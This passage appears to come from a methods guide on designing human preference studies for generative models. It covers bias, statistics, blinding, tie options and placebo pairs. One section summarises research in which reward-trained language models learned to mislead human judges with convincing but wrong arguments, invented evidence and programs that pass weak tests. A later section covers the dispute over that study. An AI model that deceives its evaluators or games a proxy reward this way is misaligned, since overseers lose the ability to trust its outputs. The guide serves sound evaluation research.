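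Researchers can weaken the effect by using different judges, or at least different sessions, for each criterion. *Evaluating the State-of-the-Art of End-to-End Natural Language Generation* (2019) describes a competition for programs that turn structured data into sentences, in which crowdworkers rated quality in one task and naturalness in another. They did not see the input data in the naturalness task, so they could not mark a fluent sentence down for leaving out a fact. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), a survey of such evaluations, reports that separate tasks reduce the correlation between criteria but cost more.

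Using separate judges for each quality prevents one answer from influencing the next, but each judge still sees the whole output. Hosking and colleagues used different groups to rate errors, overall quality and assertiveness, and an assertive tone still affected how judges marked errors. Hiding the irrelevant parts of the output can reduce this influence. For *TIQA* (2026), a study of lettering in generated images, judges rated text quality from pictures that contained only the text areas, and rated the quality of the whole image in a separate task. A test of a text-recognition reward could do the same by showing judges the cropped lettering beside the requested wording. Judges of visual quality need the full image but not the prompt, and without the prompt they are less likely to check the spelling.

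The order of the questions matters when one person answers them all. Hosking and colleagues found that checking a text for errors first influenced the overall rating that followed. Asking the overall question first avoids this, but it may commit the judge to a favourite before the detailed questions. In a panel, separate judges can answer the overall question, or the order can vary between judges so that neither influence dominates. With a single judge, the order can only vary between prompts.

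Precise definitions also help, particularly where two axes could overlap. Under Han and colleagues' instructions, a malformed letter could count as both a text error and an "obvious artifact" that lowers visual quality. A sentence assigning malformed letters to one axis would have settled this. Hosking and colleagues expect clear instructions, several examples and trained judges to reduce the halo effect but not eliminate it.

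A researcher can also measure a panel's halo effect. The researcher takes an image with a misspelt sign, corrects only the spelling, tells the judges to ignore the lettering, and asks which version has better visual quality. If they favour the corrected version much more often than the original, their votes on visual quality partly reflect spelling.

### Combining the axes

Researchers often want a single number, but averaging the results for several qualities requires deciding how much each one matters. Suppose the optimised model has a net preference of +0.40 on text accuracy and −0.30 on visual quality. With equal weights the average is +0.05, a slight improvement. If visual quality counts twice as much as text accuracy, the average is −0.07. The right weights depend on what the images are for, so they can't be determined from the votes. Pooling all the votes on both qualities into one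 win rate also weights the qualities, but the weights are harder to see.

A combined score can rise even when most of its components fall. Han and colleagues rank models by an "overall gain", the average percentage change in four automatic scores relative to the starting model at a guidance strength of 4.5. FlowDPO at a strength of 2.0 has an overall gain of +4.0%, although all three held-out metrics are below that baseline. The average is positive because it includes text accuracy, the score that the training was meant to raise, which is 58% higher.

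ThermoDPO-weighted has the larger overall gain, 16.0% against 13.1% for rejection sampling fine-tuning, but leaving out text accuracy changes the winner. On the three held-out metrics alone, rejection sampling fine-tuning gains about 9.0% and ThermoDPO-weighted 5.5%. Rejection sampling fine-tuning leads whenever text accuracy has less than about 14% of the weight. A developer of sign-making software might reasonably give text accuracy far more weight than that, but someone checking for reward hacking has good reason to exclude it.

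Averaging the axes also gives extra weight to any quality that is split across more than one of them, even if nobody intended it. Two of the five axes used by Yan and colleagues concern the match to the prompt, so together they would make up 40% of the average.

Reward models for images also weigh qualities against each other, since they score both attractiveness and the match to the prompt. Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026) note in *Position* that it is unclear how these models weigh the two when they conflict. To find out, they wrote prompts that asked for unattractive features, such as poor lighting or clashing colours, and paired an image made from each prompt with one made from an ordinary version of it. HPSv3 gave the higher score to the image that fitted the request better in only 38% of pairs. BLIP, an image-text matching model not trained on human preferences, did so in 97%. HPSv3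 evidently put conventional attractiveness ahead of the request. A human judge asked only "which is better?" might do the same without the researcher knowing.

Taking the lowest score is an alternative to averaging. *Visual Persona* (2025) concerns a model that places a person from a photograph in a new scene. Human raters judged how well each image preserved the person's identity and how well it matched the prompt, and the lower score counted. A perfect scene with the wrong face scores badly under this rule. For pairwise votes, the equivalent rule is that the optimised model must not lose on any axis. This also expresses a value judgement, since it forbids even a tiny loss on one axis in exchange for a large gain on another, but readers can see the rule and disagree with it. The safest course is to publish the result for each axis separately and to add a combined figure only with its weights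 and the reason for them.

### Many axes mean many tests

Each additional axis also makes it more likely that a striking result will appear by chance. *Alchemist* (2025), a study of training data for image models, used four axes: relevance to the prompt, aesthetic quality, complexity and fidelity. Three professional judges compared each pair, and the majority decided. The researchers ran a separate two-sided binomial test on each axis. The test gives a p-value, the probability of a split at least as uneven as the observed one if both models were equally likely to win. By convention, a p-value below 0.05 counts as significant.

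A study with four axes and three baselines has 12 such tests. If no real differences exist and the tests are independent, the chance that at least one of them comes out significant is

1 − 0.95¹² ≈ 0.46

so the researcher has a 46% chance of something to report when there is nothing to find. In practice the tests are not independent, because the same judges and the same outputs appear in several of them. That usually lowers the figure, but it remains well above 5% unless the tests nearly duplicate one another.

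The *Holm correction* keeps the chance of any false positive at or below 5%, however the tests depend on one another. The researcher sorts the p-values from smallest to largest. The smallest must be no greater than 0.05/12, or about 0.0042. If it passes, the next must be no greater than 0.05/11, or about 0.0045, the one after that 0.05/10, and so on. The procedure stops at the first p-value above its limit, and that result and all the remaining ones count as not significant. Suppose the five smallest p-values are 0.001, 0.004, 0.012, 0.030 and 0.041. Each would be significant on its own, but only 0.001 and 0.004 remain significant under the Holm correction, because 0.012 is above the third limit of 0.005.

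The correction guards against false alarms, but in a small study it also makes real damage easier to miss. With 30 decisive votes on one axis, a single test is significant when one model wins at least 21 of them. To pass the first Holm limit, the model needs 24 wins, a win rate of 80% instead of 70%. If a developer tests a dozen combinations, corrects for all of them and reports "no significant loss of quality", the correction may have made such a loss very hard to detect.

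A claim that requires several significant results at once needs no correction for multiple tests. Suppose a researcher will report a trade-off only if people significantly prefer the optimised model on text accuracy and significantly prefer the starting model on visual quality. If either half of that claim is false, its test will pass at most 5% of the time, so the researcher will wrongly report a trade-off at most 5% of the time. A claim that training harmed at least one of four qualities does need a correction, because a chance result on any of the four tests would be enough to support it.

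Instead of correcting all 12 tests, a researcher can name one primary comparison before the study starts and test only that one at the 5% level. For a text-recognition reward, a sensible choice is to compare the visual quality of the optimised model with that of the starting model. A result of 21 out of 30 is then statistically significant. The other 11 comparisons still belong in the report, but as leads for a further study. If the damage turns up in a different quality, the researcher needs new votes to confirm it. The choice also has to be on record before anyone sees the votes, because a researcher who picks the most striking of 12 results and calls it primary afterwards still runs the 46% risk.

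## Who judges, how the comparison is run and what can mislead people

A panel with well-defined axes and honest judges can still give the wrong answer, for instance if the researcher picks flattering outputs or always shows the optimised model's output on the left. Most precautions against such errors take little effort.

### Choosing the prompts and outputs

The researcher should draw prompts at random from a test set that existed before anyone looked at the outputs. If people would prefer each model's output on 50 of 100 prompts, someone who shows only the 30 most impressive successes can report a 100% win rate for a model that is no better than the other. Han and colleagues used the first 30 prompts of their test set, which also prevents selection by result, but this is safe only if the file is in no particular order. If shop signs come first and book covers later, people will judge only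 shop signs.

Each model should get one attempt per prompt. Suppose a researcher generates four images with the optimised model, keeps the best, and shows it beside a single image from the starting model. If the models are equally good, each of the five images is equally likely to be the best, and four of them came from the optimised model. A judge who shares the researcher's taste will choose the optimised model 80% of the time. With n attempts the figure is n/(n + 1), so discarding even one image per prompt produces a 67% win rate even though the models are equally good.

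Both models should also use the same settings. Han and colleagues found that guidance strength alone considerably changed the starting model's text accuracy, so comparing models at different strengths would confuse the effect of the setting with the effect of training.

Selecting which agents viewers see can be legitimate if readers know about it. Qian, Diaz and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Reward Design from Language*, compared two ways of writing rewards for simulated robots and cooks. Viewers rated how well each agent followed its instructions, but they saw only agents that had completed the task. In the cooking game, sometimes only two of the eight rewards written the older way had produced an agent that did so. The ratings therefore apply only to successful agents and don't measure how often each method succeeds. Because the paper discloses the filter and reports completion rates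 separately, readers can take both into account.

### Hiding the source and balancing the sides

Neither the judges nor the person running the session should know which model made which output. *Effect of product branding, age and sex of rater* (Hunt, 1993) describes a study in which people who usually drank a brand of coffee rated it higher when they could see the name, while other people rated it about the same either way. A researcher who has spent months on the optimised model could favour it in the same way. File names, captions and image sizes can all reveal the source, so a script should rename and resize the outputs.

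Position also affects which option people choose. Hunt analysed a test in which 8,000 people each chewed two gums, one after the other, and said which they liked better. Every gum came first equally often, so without a position effect people would have chosen the first gum 50% of the time. They chose it 63.4% of the time when the gums were unlabelled and 58.2% when they could see the brands. The bias also varied with the question. Among people who stated a preference about unlabelled gums, 66% said the first one had the better aroma, but only 54% said it was softer. A panel that votes on several axes may have a different position bias on each.

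Chewing gum tests are a better guide to speech clips, which people hear in sequence, than to images shown side by side. But *The Hubble Image Similarity Project* (2025), in which people picked out similar astronomical images from randomly ordered rows, also found a small but statistically significant preference for the first image in a row, clearest where the images were very alike. Hunt reports the same tendency in an older whiskey test, where the bias towards the first glass was strongest when both glasses held the same whiskey. This is a problem for tests of light training, which often produce outputs that are hard to tell apart.

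The direction of position bias is hard to predict, so researchers can't remove it afterwards with a standard correction. In a set of 463 product tests that Hunt cites, people favoured the first product in 31%, the second in 36% and neither in the rest. *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators* (2023) had 75 crowd workers compare chatbot answers and found no more sign of position bias than random answering would produce.

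Researchers cannot correct for position bias afterward if a study used a fixed order. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), one set of four-choice questions always listed the correct answer first. People chose the first option 38.2% of the time on those questions and 20.9% of the time on questions with a random order. The difference may come partly from position bias and partly from people knowing the answer, and there is no way to tell from the data how much each contributed.

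Tossing a coin to decide the order of each pair solves most of the problem, but in a small study the split can be uneven. With 30 pairs, it is 20 to 10 or worse about one time in ten. If the models are equally good and judges favour the first output as strongly as Hunt's tasters did, a model that comes first in 20 of the 30 pairs has an expected win rate of 54.5%. It is better to put the optimised model on the left in exactly 15 pairs, chosen at random.

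Balancing the order stops position bias from favouring either model, but votes that follow position still add noise and pull the win rate towards 50%. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) measured position bias in automatic judges that saw every pair in both orders, and in the median run position decided 40% of the pairs. If 40% of a panel's votes followed position and the rest favoured the optimised model 70% of the time, the observed win rate would be 0.6 × 70% + 0.4 × 50% = 62%.

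Bugakova, Fedorova and colleagues (2019), in *Aggregation of pairwise comparisons with reduction of biases*, built a statistical model to undo this mixing. In simplified form, the probability that a judge picks output A is

w × q + (1 − w) × b

where w is the share of the judge's answers that depend on quality, q is the probability of picking A on quality, and b is the probability of picking A because of irrelevant features such as its screen position or background design. The method estimates w and b for each judge from the votes. That takes many votes per judge, so a small panel does better to rely on balancing.

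### Fixing the rules and keeping a record

The researcher should write down the instructions and the analysis before collecting any votes. If the definition of visual quality changes halfway through, early and late votes measure different things. A short pilot with a few people can reveal confusing wording, but the pilot votes should stay out of the results. In *PANEL* (2026), Spanio, Poltronieri and Rocamora describe their software for running such studies, which locks the design once collection starts and stores pilot answers separately.

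The rule for excluding judges matters most, because exclusions can create a result. Suppose 40 judges are split evenly between two models, and the researcher drops ten for carelessness. If eight of those ten prefer the starting model, the remaining judges favour the optimised model by 18 to 12. A rule set in advance, and based on something other than the votes, removes the temptation to decide who was careless after seeing what they chose. Qian and colleagues recruited 40 people and kept the 30 who passed their checks. Their main text mentions only the 30 usable responses, but an appendix gives both numbers and the reason for the exclusions.

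The researcher should log every vote, along with the judge, the prompt, the two files, their positions, the answer and the time taken. Readers can then add back the votes of excluded judges and see whether the conclusion changes. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* attributes the rarity of replicable results in human evaluations of generated text to poor documentation.

### Authors, experts, crowd workers and users

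The choice of judges determines which flaws the panel can find.

| Judges | Strength | Weakness | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors | Know the model's typical faults | Have a stake in the result and may recognise the outputs | Almost nothing beyond their time |
| Experts | Can find errors that need training or knowledge | May object to things that users don't mind | High per vote |
| Crowd workers | Provide many independent opinions quickly | May rush and often miss factual errors | Low per vote |
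| Intended users | Know what matters in actual use | May be hard to recruit and may lack the knowledge to check facts | Varies |

Removing the labels doesn't fully blind an author who acts as a judge. After looking at hundreds of outputs during development, an author knows the model's habits, such as a recurring colour scheme or a way of ending sentences. Anyone who had read a few of the Reddit summaries that end in "pls halp" would have recognised the most heavily trained model at once. A researcher can test for this by asking judges, after they vote, to guess which output came from the optimised model. A judge may guess correctly just by assuming that the better output came from that model, so guesses on pairs the judge called a tie are more revealing. If most of those are right, the judge can tell the models apart by style.

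Pay for judges varies with the skill needed. Qian and colleagues paid $3 for a session that took 14 minutes on average and covered four or six videos, so each rated video cost 50 to 75 cents. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) paid students with Python experience $1 to $9 to judge one program, which took about nine minutes. This is a different Wen from the one who tested how well reward-model accuracy predicts the outcome of training. If three people each judged 30 pairs, their 90 votes would cost about $45 at the lowest of these rates and $810 at the highest.

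Intended users can be more perceptive than their lack of formal training suggests. Hunt cites a test in which 180 people tried to tell two colas apart, and heavy cola drinkers did better than light ones. For an image model that makes shop signs, people who commission signs may notice an unusable layout that a computer-science student would accept. But experts are still needed where quality depends on facts that users don't know.

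### Checking whether judges pay attention

An *attention check* is a question with a known answer that any careful person should get right. Before showing the videos, Qian and colleagues asked about the instructions, for example whether a robot could safely cross a danger zone while delivering food. After each video, they asked what had happened in it, such as the order in which the robot delivered the objects. In the Hubble project, some pages included the reference image among the candidates, so one choice was plainly correct. For recordings, playback time shows whether the judge heard the whole clip, and PANEL records it automatically.

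Passing such checks shows that a judge was paying attention, but not that the judge can see a subtle difference. To test this more directly, the researcher repeats some pairs much later with the sides swapped, and counts how often the judge picks the same output. Without the swap, a judge who always clicks left would appear perfectly consistent.

If a judge picks a preferred output with probability q each time, and never calls a tie, the two answers will agree with probability

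q² + (1 − q)²

A judge who guesses has a q of 0.5, where q is the chance of picking the option they usually prefer, and gives the same answer to a repeated pair half the time. At q = 0.8 this self-agreement is 68%, and at q = 0.9 it is 82%. Agreement of about 70% therefore corresponds to a fairly reliable judge, even though it may look poor. A handful of repeats can't measure agreement well. With six repeated pairs, a judge who guesses every time has an 11% chance of agreeing with themselves on at least five. Judges may also remember their first answer, which makes them look more consistent than they are.

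Low agreement can mean that the judge is careless or that the outputs are nearly equal. Excluding inconsistent judges may remove honest people who saw no difference. Placebo pairs, which contain no real difference, help show how such people answer. Consistency doesn't guarantee accuracy, since a judge who always prefers the longer answer will make the same choice every time a pair is repeated.

### Votes as another proxy

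Preference votes are an imperfect measure of quality. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of automatic judges, found that people chose the longer of two responses in 60.2% of comparisons, while automatic judges did so in 64.9% on the same material. Longer responses may deserve some of those wins because they contain more useful information. *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases* found almost no preference for length among its crowd workers, who chose the longer answer 52% of the time. The preference for length evidently depends on the people and the task, so researchers should at least publish response lengths with the votes.

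If a reward model has learned a bias towards length or confidence from human choices, training can raise both the proxy reward and the win rate. The study then shows no divergence between the two, even if the outputs have become less accurate.

Wen and colleagues looked for this in two tasks. In the first, a language model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the second, it wrote a Python program. In both tasks, whether the result is correct doesn't depend on how convincing the output is. Several people had worked out the answers to the reading questions without a time limit, and a program counted as correct if it passed all its tests, which averaged 34 per program.

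Wen and colleagues trained the reading model on a reward from either a reward model built for this task or a general one trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots. The programming reward was simpler and required only that a program pass the two easiest tests. They chose it because people in a pilot study had checked programs with about two simple tests of their own.

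For each task, the researchers sampled 250 questions at random. They hired 35 people through the freelance site Upwork for the reading task and ten students for the programming task. Judges had three minutes for each answer or ten for each program, did not know which model had produced it, and saw each question only once. They rated outputs one at a time, not in pairs, by stating how confident they were that each was correct. A confidence above 50% counted as approval.

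| Reward used in training | Change in approval | Wrong outputs approved before training | Wrong outputs approved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model built for the reading task | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| General reward model, reading task | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Two easiest tests, programming task | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. The last two columns use only questions that both models got wrong, so the increase in judges' errors can't be due to a change in which questions the model failed. Carelessness is also unlikely to explain it, because judges used the full three minutes on the reading task for both models and spent slightly longer on programs from the optimised one. Nor was the increase limited to a few people, since between 71% and 90% of judges, depending on the reward, made more errors after the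 model was trained.

The optimised reading model gave more consistent arguments and more believable invented evidence. Some of the optimised programs were wrong but passed every test the judge wrote. A footnote discloses that the researchers first focused on a different set of questions and later reweighted the results, which is a weakness in the procedure.

### The dispute over the training setup

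The paper attributes these results to a standard training procedure. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute this in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They inspected the code and found that the reward models for the reading task were never given the passage. The reward models could therefore reward a plausible argument but could not check it. The language model was given only the beginning of each passage during training. Chandna and colleagues used GPT-4o to compare the full and shortened passages, and it classified 86% to 89% of the shortened ones as lacking the information needed to answer. A model trained this way can hardly learn to answer correctly, though it can still learn to sound convincing.

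They then retrained with the general reward model, gave both models the full passage, switched to the newer Llama 3.1, and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original setup it had stayed near 50%. When they again shortened the passage for the language model and withheld it from the reward model, but kept the other changes, accuracy was hardly better than guessing. This suggests that most of the gain came from giving both models the full passage.

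But even in that last run, accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose, so the original pattern also depended on the older language model or its prompts.

Chandna and colleagues' criticism is limited because they did not repeat the human study or retrain with the reward model built for the reading task. They found that training had cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions in the programming task, but they would be surprised if this and similar faults explained most of the result in that task. They also accept that training on human feedback can create an incentive to mislead people.

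Wen and colleagues replied that the flaws in the rewards were part of the design. They argued that real judges often lack the time to check a long source, and that withholding the passage from the reward model imitates this. They added that many developers shorten inputs to save computing power, and that nothing in the training explicitly rewarded deceiving people. This is a reasonable defence of the experiment as a study of flawed supervision, but a weaker one of the word "standard", especially since, according to Chandna and colleagues, the paper never mentioned the missing text.

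The criticism does not invalidate the human measurements, because the judges did approve more wrong outputs from the optimised models. How often ordinary training has this effect is still an open question. The result matters for testing a proxy reward because it shows that human approval can rise without any improvement in accuracy.

### Helping judges find errors

The simplest remedy is to give judges more time. The reading passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), which take most people around 15 minutes to read. The judges had three minutes, so they had to rely heavily on the model's argument. A researcher who can't allow full reading time for every pair can allow it for a random subset and check whether the votes change.

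Judges can compare the output with a reference, such as the source passage, a correct solution or the requested wording of a sign. A reference helps only if they have time to use it, as the reading task shows. Pointing judges to the relevant paragraph saves time, but someone other than the model should choose it, since Wen and colleagues found that models also selected misleading fragments of the source.

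Tools can take over mechanical checks. Chandna and colleagues describe a quotation checker that marks whether each quoted passage appears word for word in the source. It catches invented quotations but not genuine ones taken out of context. The programming judges could run the code but still approved many wrong programs because their own few tests were too easy. A larger set of tests, written by someone else and kept out of training, would have caught more errors.

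When judging accuracy takes specialist knowledge, the researcher can have experts vote on factual accuracy as a separate axis, while ordinary users vote on clarity or appeal. The experts should check each output against the facts before comparing the two, and should be able to mark both as wrong. Otherwise a win on accuracy may mean only that one output had fewer errors.

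## What a tie option changes in the answers

Sometimes a judge has no reason to prefer either output in a pair. A study can offer a tie button for these cases or use *forced choice*, in which the judge must pick one output. According to the standard for paired preference tests from the standards organisation ASTM, the judge must do so even if the pick is random. The two formats can produce different results from the same judges and outputs.

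### What judges do when they can't choose

García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana (2017), in *The Indecision Model of Psychophysical Performance in Dual-Presentation Tasks*, describe how a judge decides. Each output makes an impression whose strength varies randomly from one viewing to the next. The judge picks the output with the stronger impression if its lead is large enough, and is otherwise undecided. An undecided judge presses the tie button if there is one. Under forced choice, the judge has to guess, and the guesses may lean towards one position.

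Each judge has their own threshold for how large a difference must be before they pick a winner instead of a tie, so two judges can perceive the same difference and vote differently. The table applies these assumptions to an optimised model whose outputs are better by one unit on average, where one unit is the standard deviation of a single impression. It also assumes that a judge forced to guess is equally likely to pick either output.

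| | Judge with a threshold of 0.5 | Judge with a threshold of 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Wins, ties and losses | 64%, 22%, 14% | 36%, 60%, 4% |
| Win rate | 82% | 90% |
| Net preference | +0.49 | +0.32 |
| Win rate under forced choice | 75% | 66% |

The cautious judge, who calls ties more readily, produces the higher win rate but the lower net preference. Two studies may therefore report different win rates because their judges differ in how readily they call ties, even if the difference in quality between the models is the same in both.

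A tie button doesn't remove position bias, because a judge may need a bigger lead to pick one side than the other. If two outputs are equally good, and a judge needs a lead of 2 units to pick the left one but only 1 to pick the right one, the model predicts 8% of votes for the left, 24% for the right and 68% ties. The researcher still has to balance which side the outputs appear on.

Researchers disagree about whether forced answers from undecided judges contain any information. Much forced-choice research assumes that people can act on even the faintest leaning, in which case both judges in the table would pick the better output 76% of the time. García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana object that people do report equality when a test asks whether two stimuli are the same, which they could not do if they always perceived a difference. But forced votes can't settle the matter. When García-Pérez and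 Alcalá-Quintana reanalysed published forced-choice data, their model fitted almost equally well with and without an undecided zone.

### What a tie can mean

| Meaning | Example | What it suggests about training |
|---|---|---|
| No visible difference | Two pictures of a sign that the judge can't tell apart | Training changed nothing that this judge can see |
| Different but equally good | Two different shopfronts, both attractive | Training changed the output without making it better or worse |
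| Both bad | Two illegible signs | Neither model is usable for this prompt, though one may still be worse |
| Can't decide | One picture has better lettering, the other better lighting | The question may combine qualities that need separate votes |

Jepsen and Jensen (2026) found in *Perceptual Differences and Preferences in Speech Enhancement* that perceiving a difference is not the same as having a preference. They tested four AI systems that remove noise from recordings. In one task, 92 listeners heard three clips, two of them identical, and picked the odd one out. They were right in 70% of trials, compared with 33% for guessing. In the other task, they compared two clips and could answer "No preference". Listeners could tell one system's output from the clean originals more often than chance, but on average they liked the two equally.

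The wording of the option determines which kinds of tie it collects. Jepsen and Jensen told listeners to select "No preference" when they preferred neither clip, which covers clips that sound the same as well as clips that sound different but equally pleasant. *Evaluating Microbiological Safety, Sensory Quality, and Packaging for Online Market Success* describes a consumer test of fish powder in which the option was "no preference/both the same", so we can't tell which of the two a participant meant. "Not sure" suits a judge who can't decide, but not one who is certain that the outputs are equal.

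The share of ties also depends on the criterion. In *PRIMEAPE*, judges of English responses called 96% of pairs ties on safety and 86% on truthfulness, but only 14% on overall quality. Most of the safety ties presumably mean that both responses were harmless. On naturalness, the share of ties ranged from 2.5% in Hindi to 95.1% in French. Both the responses and the judges differed between languages, and a gap this wide probably comes partly from judges having different ideas of when to call a tie.

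Separate "both good" and "both bad" buttons divide ties by the quality of the answers. Since April 2023, Chatbot Arena has had a "both are bad" button, but its other button says "tie" instead of "both good". In nearly 1.8 million votes that Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) examined in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, people chose "tie" 18.7% of the time and "both are bad" 17.0%, so a single tie button would have combined two groups of almost equal size.

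However, a "both bad" button can hide real preferences. In the model that Chen and colleagues use, a voter rejects both answers if neither reaches a private standard. If the standard is 6 and the answers are worth 5 and 3, the voter presses "both bad" despite preferring the first. In a test of a proxy reward, this could hide a divergence between the reward and human preference if training made poor outputs worse.

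The standard can also change over time. Between May 2023 and August 2024, the share of "both are bad" votes on the same pairs of unchanged models rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. The increase came from votes that would otherwise have picked a winner, while the share of ties stayed flat. Chen and colleagues found a similar rise among individual voters whom they could follow for at least a month, and it remained after they controlled for prompts and changes to the website. During 2024 the stronger model's win rate showed no trend. The shares of "both are bad" votes in studies run months apart are therefore hard to compare.

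It is safer to ask judges which output is better, with a tie allowed, and then ask separately whether each output is acceptable. This records the direction of preference even when both outputs are poor. After a tie, a short follow-up question can establish whether the judge saw any difference.

### Preferences between identical samples

Many people state a preference where no difference exists, even when they have a tie option. Food researchers measure this with placebo pairs, which are two samples of the same product. In *Paired preference tests using placebo pairs and different response options* (2008), Kim, Lee and colleagues served people pairs of crisps, orange juices and biscuits, including some placebo pairs. Most people reported a preference between the placebo samples, although they could have answered "no preference".

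Yoon, Kim and Lee (2020) call this tilt *preference bias* in *Confirmation of odd sample bias in triadic design preference tests*. One likely cause is that participants infer the expected answer from the set-up. Someone who is given two cups and asked which is better may assume that there is a difference and that a good participant will find it.

The effect is large enough to make screening impractical. *Paired Preference Tests with Reversed Hidden Demand Characteristics* (Xia, RiveraQuintero and colleagues, 2014) reports that keeping only people who pass a placebo test often leaves about 20–35% of the sample. The rest evidently stated a preference between identical products. With unusual instructions and questions designed to reverse the hint, 80–90% of people passed. The size of this improvement suggests that most false preferences come from the test situation, not from imagined differences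 in taste.

Few people choose the tie option, and some who do can taste a difference. Lam, King and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating preference and discrimination via tetradic preference testing*, asked 90 consumers to compare classic with lightly salted crisps, and a fruit drink with 8% sugar with one with 7%. Under 30% chose "no preference" in each of three types of test, all of which included identical samples. Some of those who chose it could tell the samples apart, and others couldn't. Some people who answered consistently within one type of test contradicted themselves in another.

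The speech study suggests that something similar happens with AI outputs. Jepsen and Jensen report that listeners found the odd clip in 70% of trials and stated a preference in 68%. But some of the correct answers were lucky guesses. If listeners guessed among the three clips whenever they didn't hear the difference, they heard it in only about 55% of trials, less often than they stated a preference. This evidence is indirect, because finding the odd clip among three may be harder than comparing two.

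False preferences pull the win rate towards one half. In 100 votes, for example, judges might see a real difference 40 times, choose the optimised model in 32 of those cases, and see no difference in the other 60.

| Behaviour when judges see no difference | Wins, ties and losses | Win rate | Net preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| They always call a tie | 32, 60, 8 | 80% | +0.24 |
| They state a false preference 70% of the time | 53, 18, 29 | 65% | +0.24 |
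| They must choose | 62, 0, 38 | 62% | +0.24 |

The false preferences split evenly on average here, so they do not bias the net preference. In any one study the split will not be exactly even, which adds noise.

### Setting a baseline for AI outputs

The *identicality norm* is the share of people expected to state a preference between two identical samples of a given kind of product. Christensen, Ennis and colleagues (2014) explain in *Paired preference data with a no-preference option* that the norm can differ between product categories. A researcher therefore can't use a figure for orange juice as the norm for generated images, and has to measure it on the relevant kind of output.

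Copied outputs are a poor placebo for images. Two identical images side by side may be so easy to recognize that judges immediately call a tie, even if they rarely do so on ordinary pairs. Copies work better for speech, because listeners hear one clip at a time. For images and text, a more useful placebo is a pair of outputs that the starting model produced independently for the same prompt. This shows how often judges pick a side when the two models are equal, which is the right baseline for testing whether training changed anything. It doesn't measure false preferences, because judges may have a real preference for one of the outputs.

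The baseline can reveal a split in taste that the win rate does not show. Suppose judges pick a side in 70% of placebo pairs. A training run that changed nothing should then give roughly 35% wins, 35% losses and 30% ties. If the votes are instead 45% wins, 45% losses and 10% ties, the win rate and the net preference still show no difference between the models. But the shortage of ties suggests that training did change the outputs and that some people liked the change while others disliked it, so it would be wrong to report that people had no preference.

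A small study can measure this baseline only roughly. If judges pick a side in 14 of 20 placebo pairs, the estimate is 70%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 48% to 85%. Christensen and colleagues found that an earlier significance test produced too many false positives unless the norm came from a very large sample. The analysis should therefore treat both the placebo votes and the ordinary votes as uncertain samples.

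*Paired Preference Tests* (Sung, Lee and colleagues, 2011) describes a second use of placebo pairs, which is to exclude people who avoid the "no preference" option. At the pass rates that Xia and colleagues report for ordinary instructions, this would leave about one judge in a panel of four. A small panel should instead keep everyone, and its instructions should say that some pairs come from the same model and that a tie is a good answer. These instructions may also encourage judges to choose a tie when there is a small but real difference, so they must be the same for every pair.

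### Narrower intervals, smaller differences

A tie option also affects the estimated size of a difference. Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk (2017) simulated this in *A practical guide and software for analysing pairwise comparison experiments*. They measure quality in just-objectionable differences (JODs), where a lead of 1 JOD means that 75% of people pick the better image. Their simulated judges called a tie whenever the perceived difference fell below a threshold, which averaged 0.7 JOD with a standard deviation of 0.3. They then split each tie evenly between the two images.

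In 10,000 simulated experiments, the tie option narrowed the confidence intervals but made the estimated differences too small, and this bias cancelled the benefit of the narrower intervals. For example, with a threshold of exactly 0.7 and a true lead of 1 JOD, a judge picks the better image 58% of the time, picks the worse one 13% of the time and calls a tie otherwise. Splitting the ties evenly gives the better image 73% instead of 75%, which converts to a lead of 0.9 JOD.

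This bias shrinks the difference without reversing it, so it matters more for measuring the size of the difference than for finding out which model people prefer. It also depends on the simulation's assumption that judges without a tie button act on every difference they perceive, however small. Real judges might instead choose at random when the difference is below their threshold, and the simulation can't show which assumption is right. If they do choose at random, forced choice would give the same 73% and lose its advantage.

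Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk recommend forced choice, in part because their software can't model ties. They add that correcting the bias would require votes on identical pairs, which is another reason to include placebo pairs in a study that allows ties.

### Are ties a sign that two models are close?

Two analyses of Chatbot Arena votes appear to have opposite results. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, examined pairs of models with at least 200 decisive votes each. The median tie rate was 11.4% overall and 21.1% among pairs with a margin of at most 0.10 in either direction. Across all the pairs examined, the tie rate and the size of the margin had a correlation of −0.575, so closer pairs tended to have higher tie rates.

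Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reached a different conclusion in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*. They grouped 106,000 votes by the gap between the two models' ratings and found that ties were about equally common at almost every gap. Ties were slightly rarer, at 0.89 to 0.96 times the usual rate, only in the tenth of votes with the widest gaps.

Tang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 score 3,000 prompts for difficulty and subjectivity on scales from 0 to 5. Ties were 1.37 times as likely on the easiest prompts and 1.35 times as likely on the most objective ones. Rating systems also predicted later votes slightly better when they ignored ties instead of using them to move the two ratings closer. The relative gain was 0.5% to 3.0%, depending on the system, and ignoring the same number of randomly chosen votes gave no such gain.

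The analyses measure closeness differently. Lee's margin comes from the decisive votes between the two models. A rating gap summarises each model's record against all its opponents, so it measures less directly how people choose between those two. Lee also compares averages over hundreds of votes, which smooth out differences between prompts, while Tang and colleagues look at individual votes, where those differences remain.

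They probably also count different things as ties. Tang and colleagues report 30–40% ties in their data, which matches the combined share of Arena's "tie" and "both are bad" votes in the study by Chen and colleagues. Lee's median of 11.4% looks more like the share of "tie" votes alone. Voters can choose "both are bad" for two useless answers even when the models' ratings are far apart, so counting those votes as ties would weaken any link between ties and close ratings.

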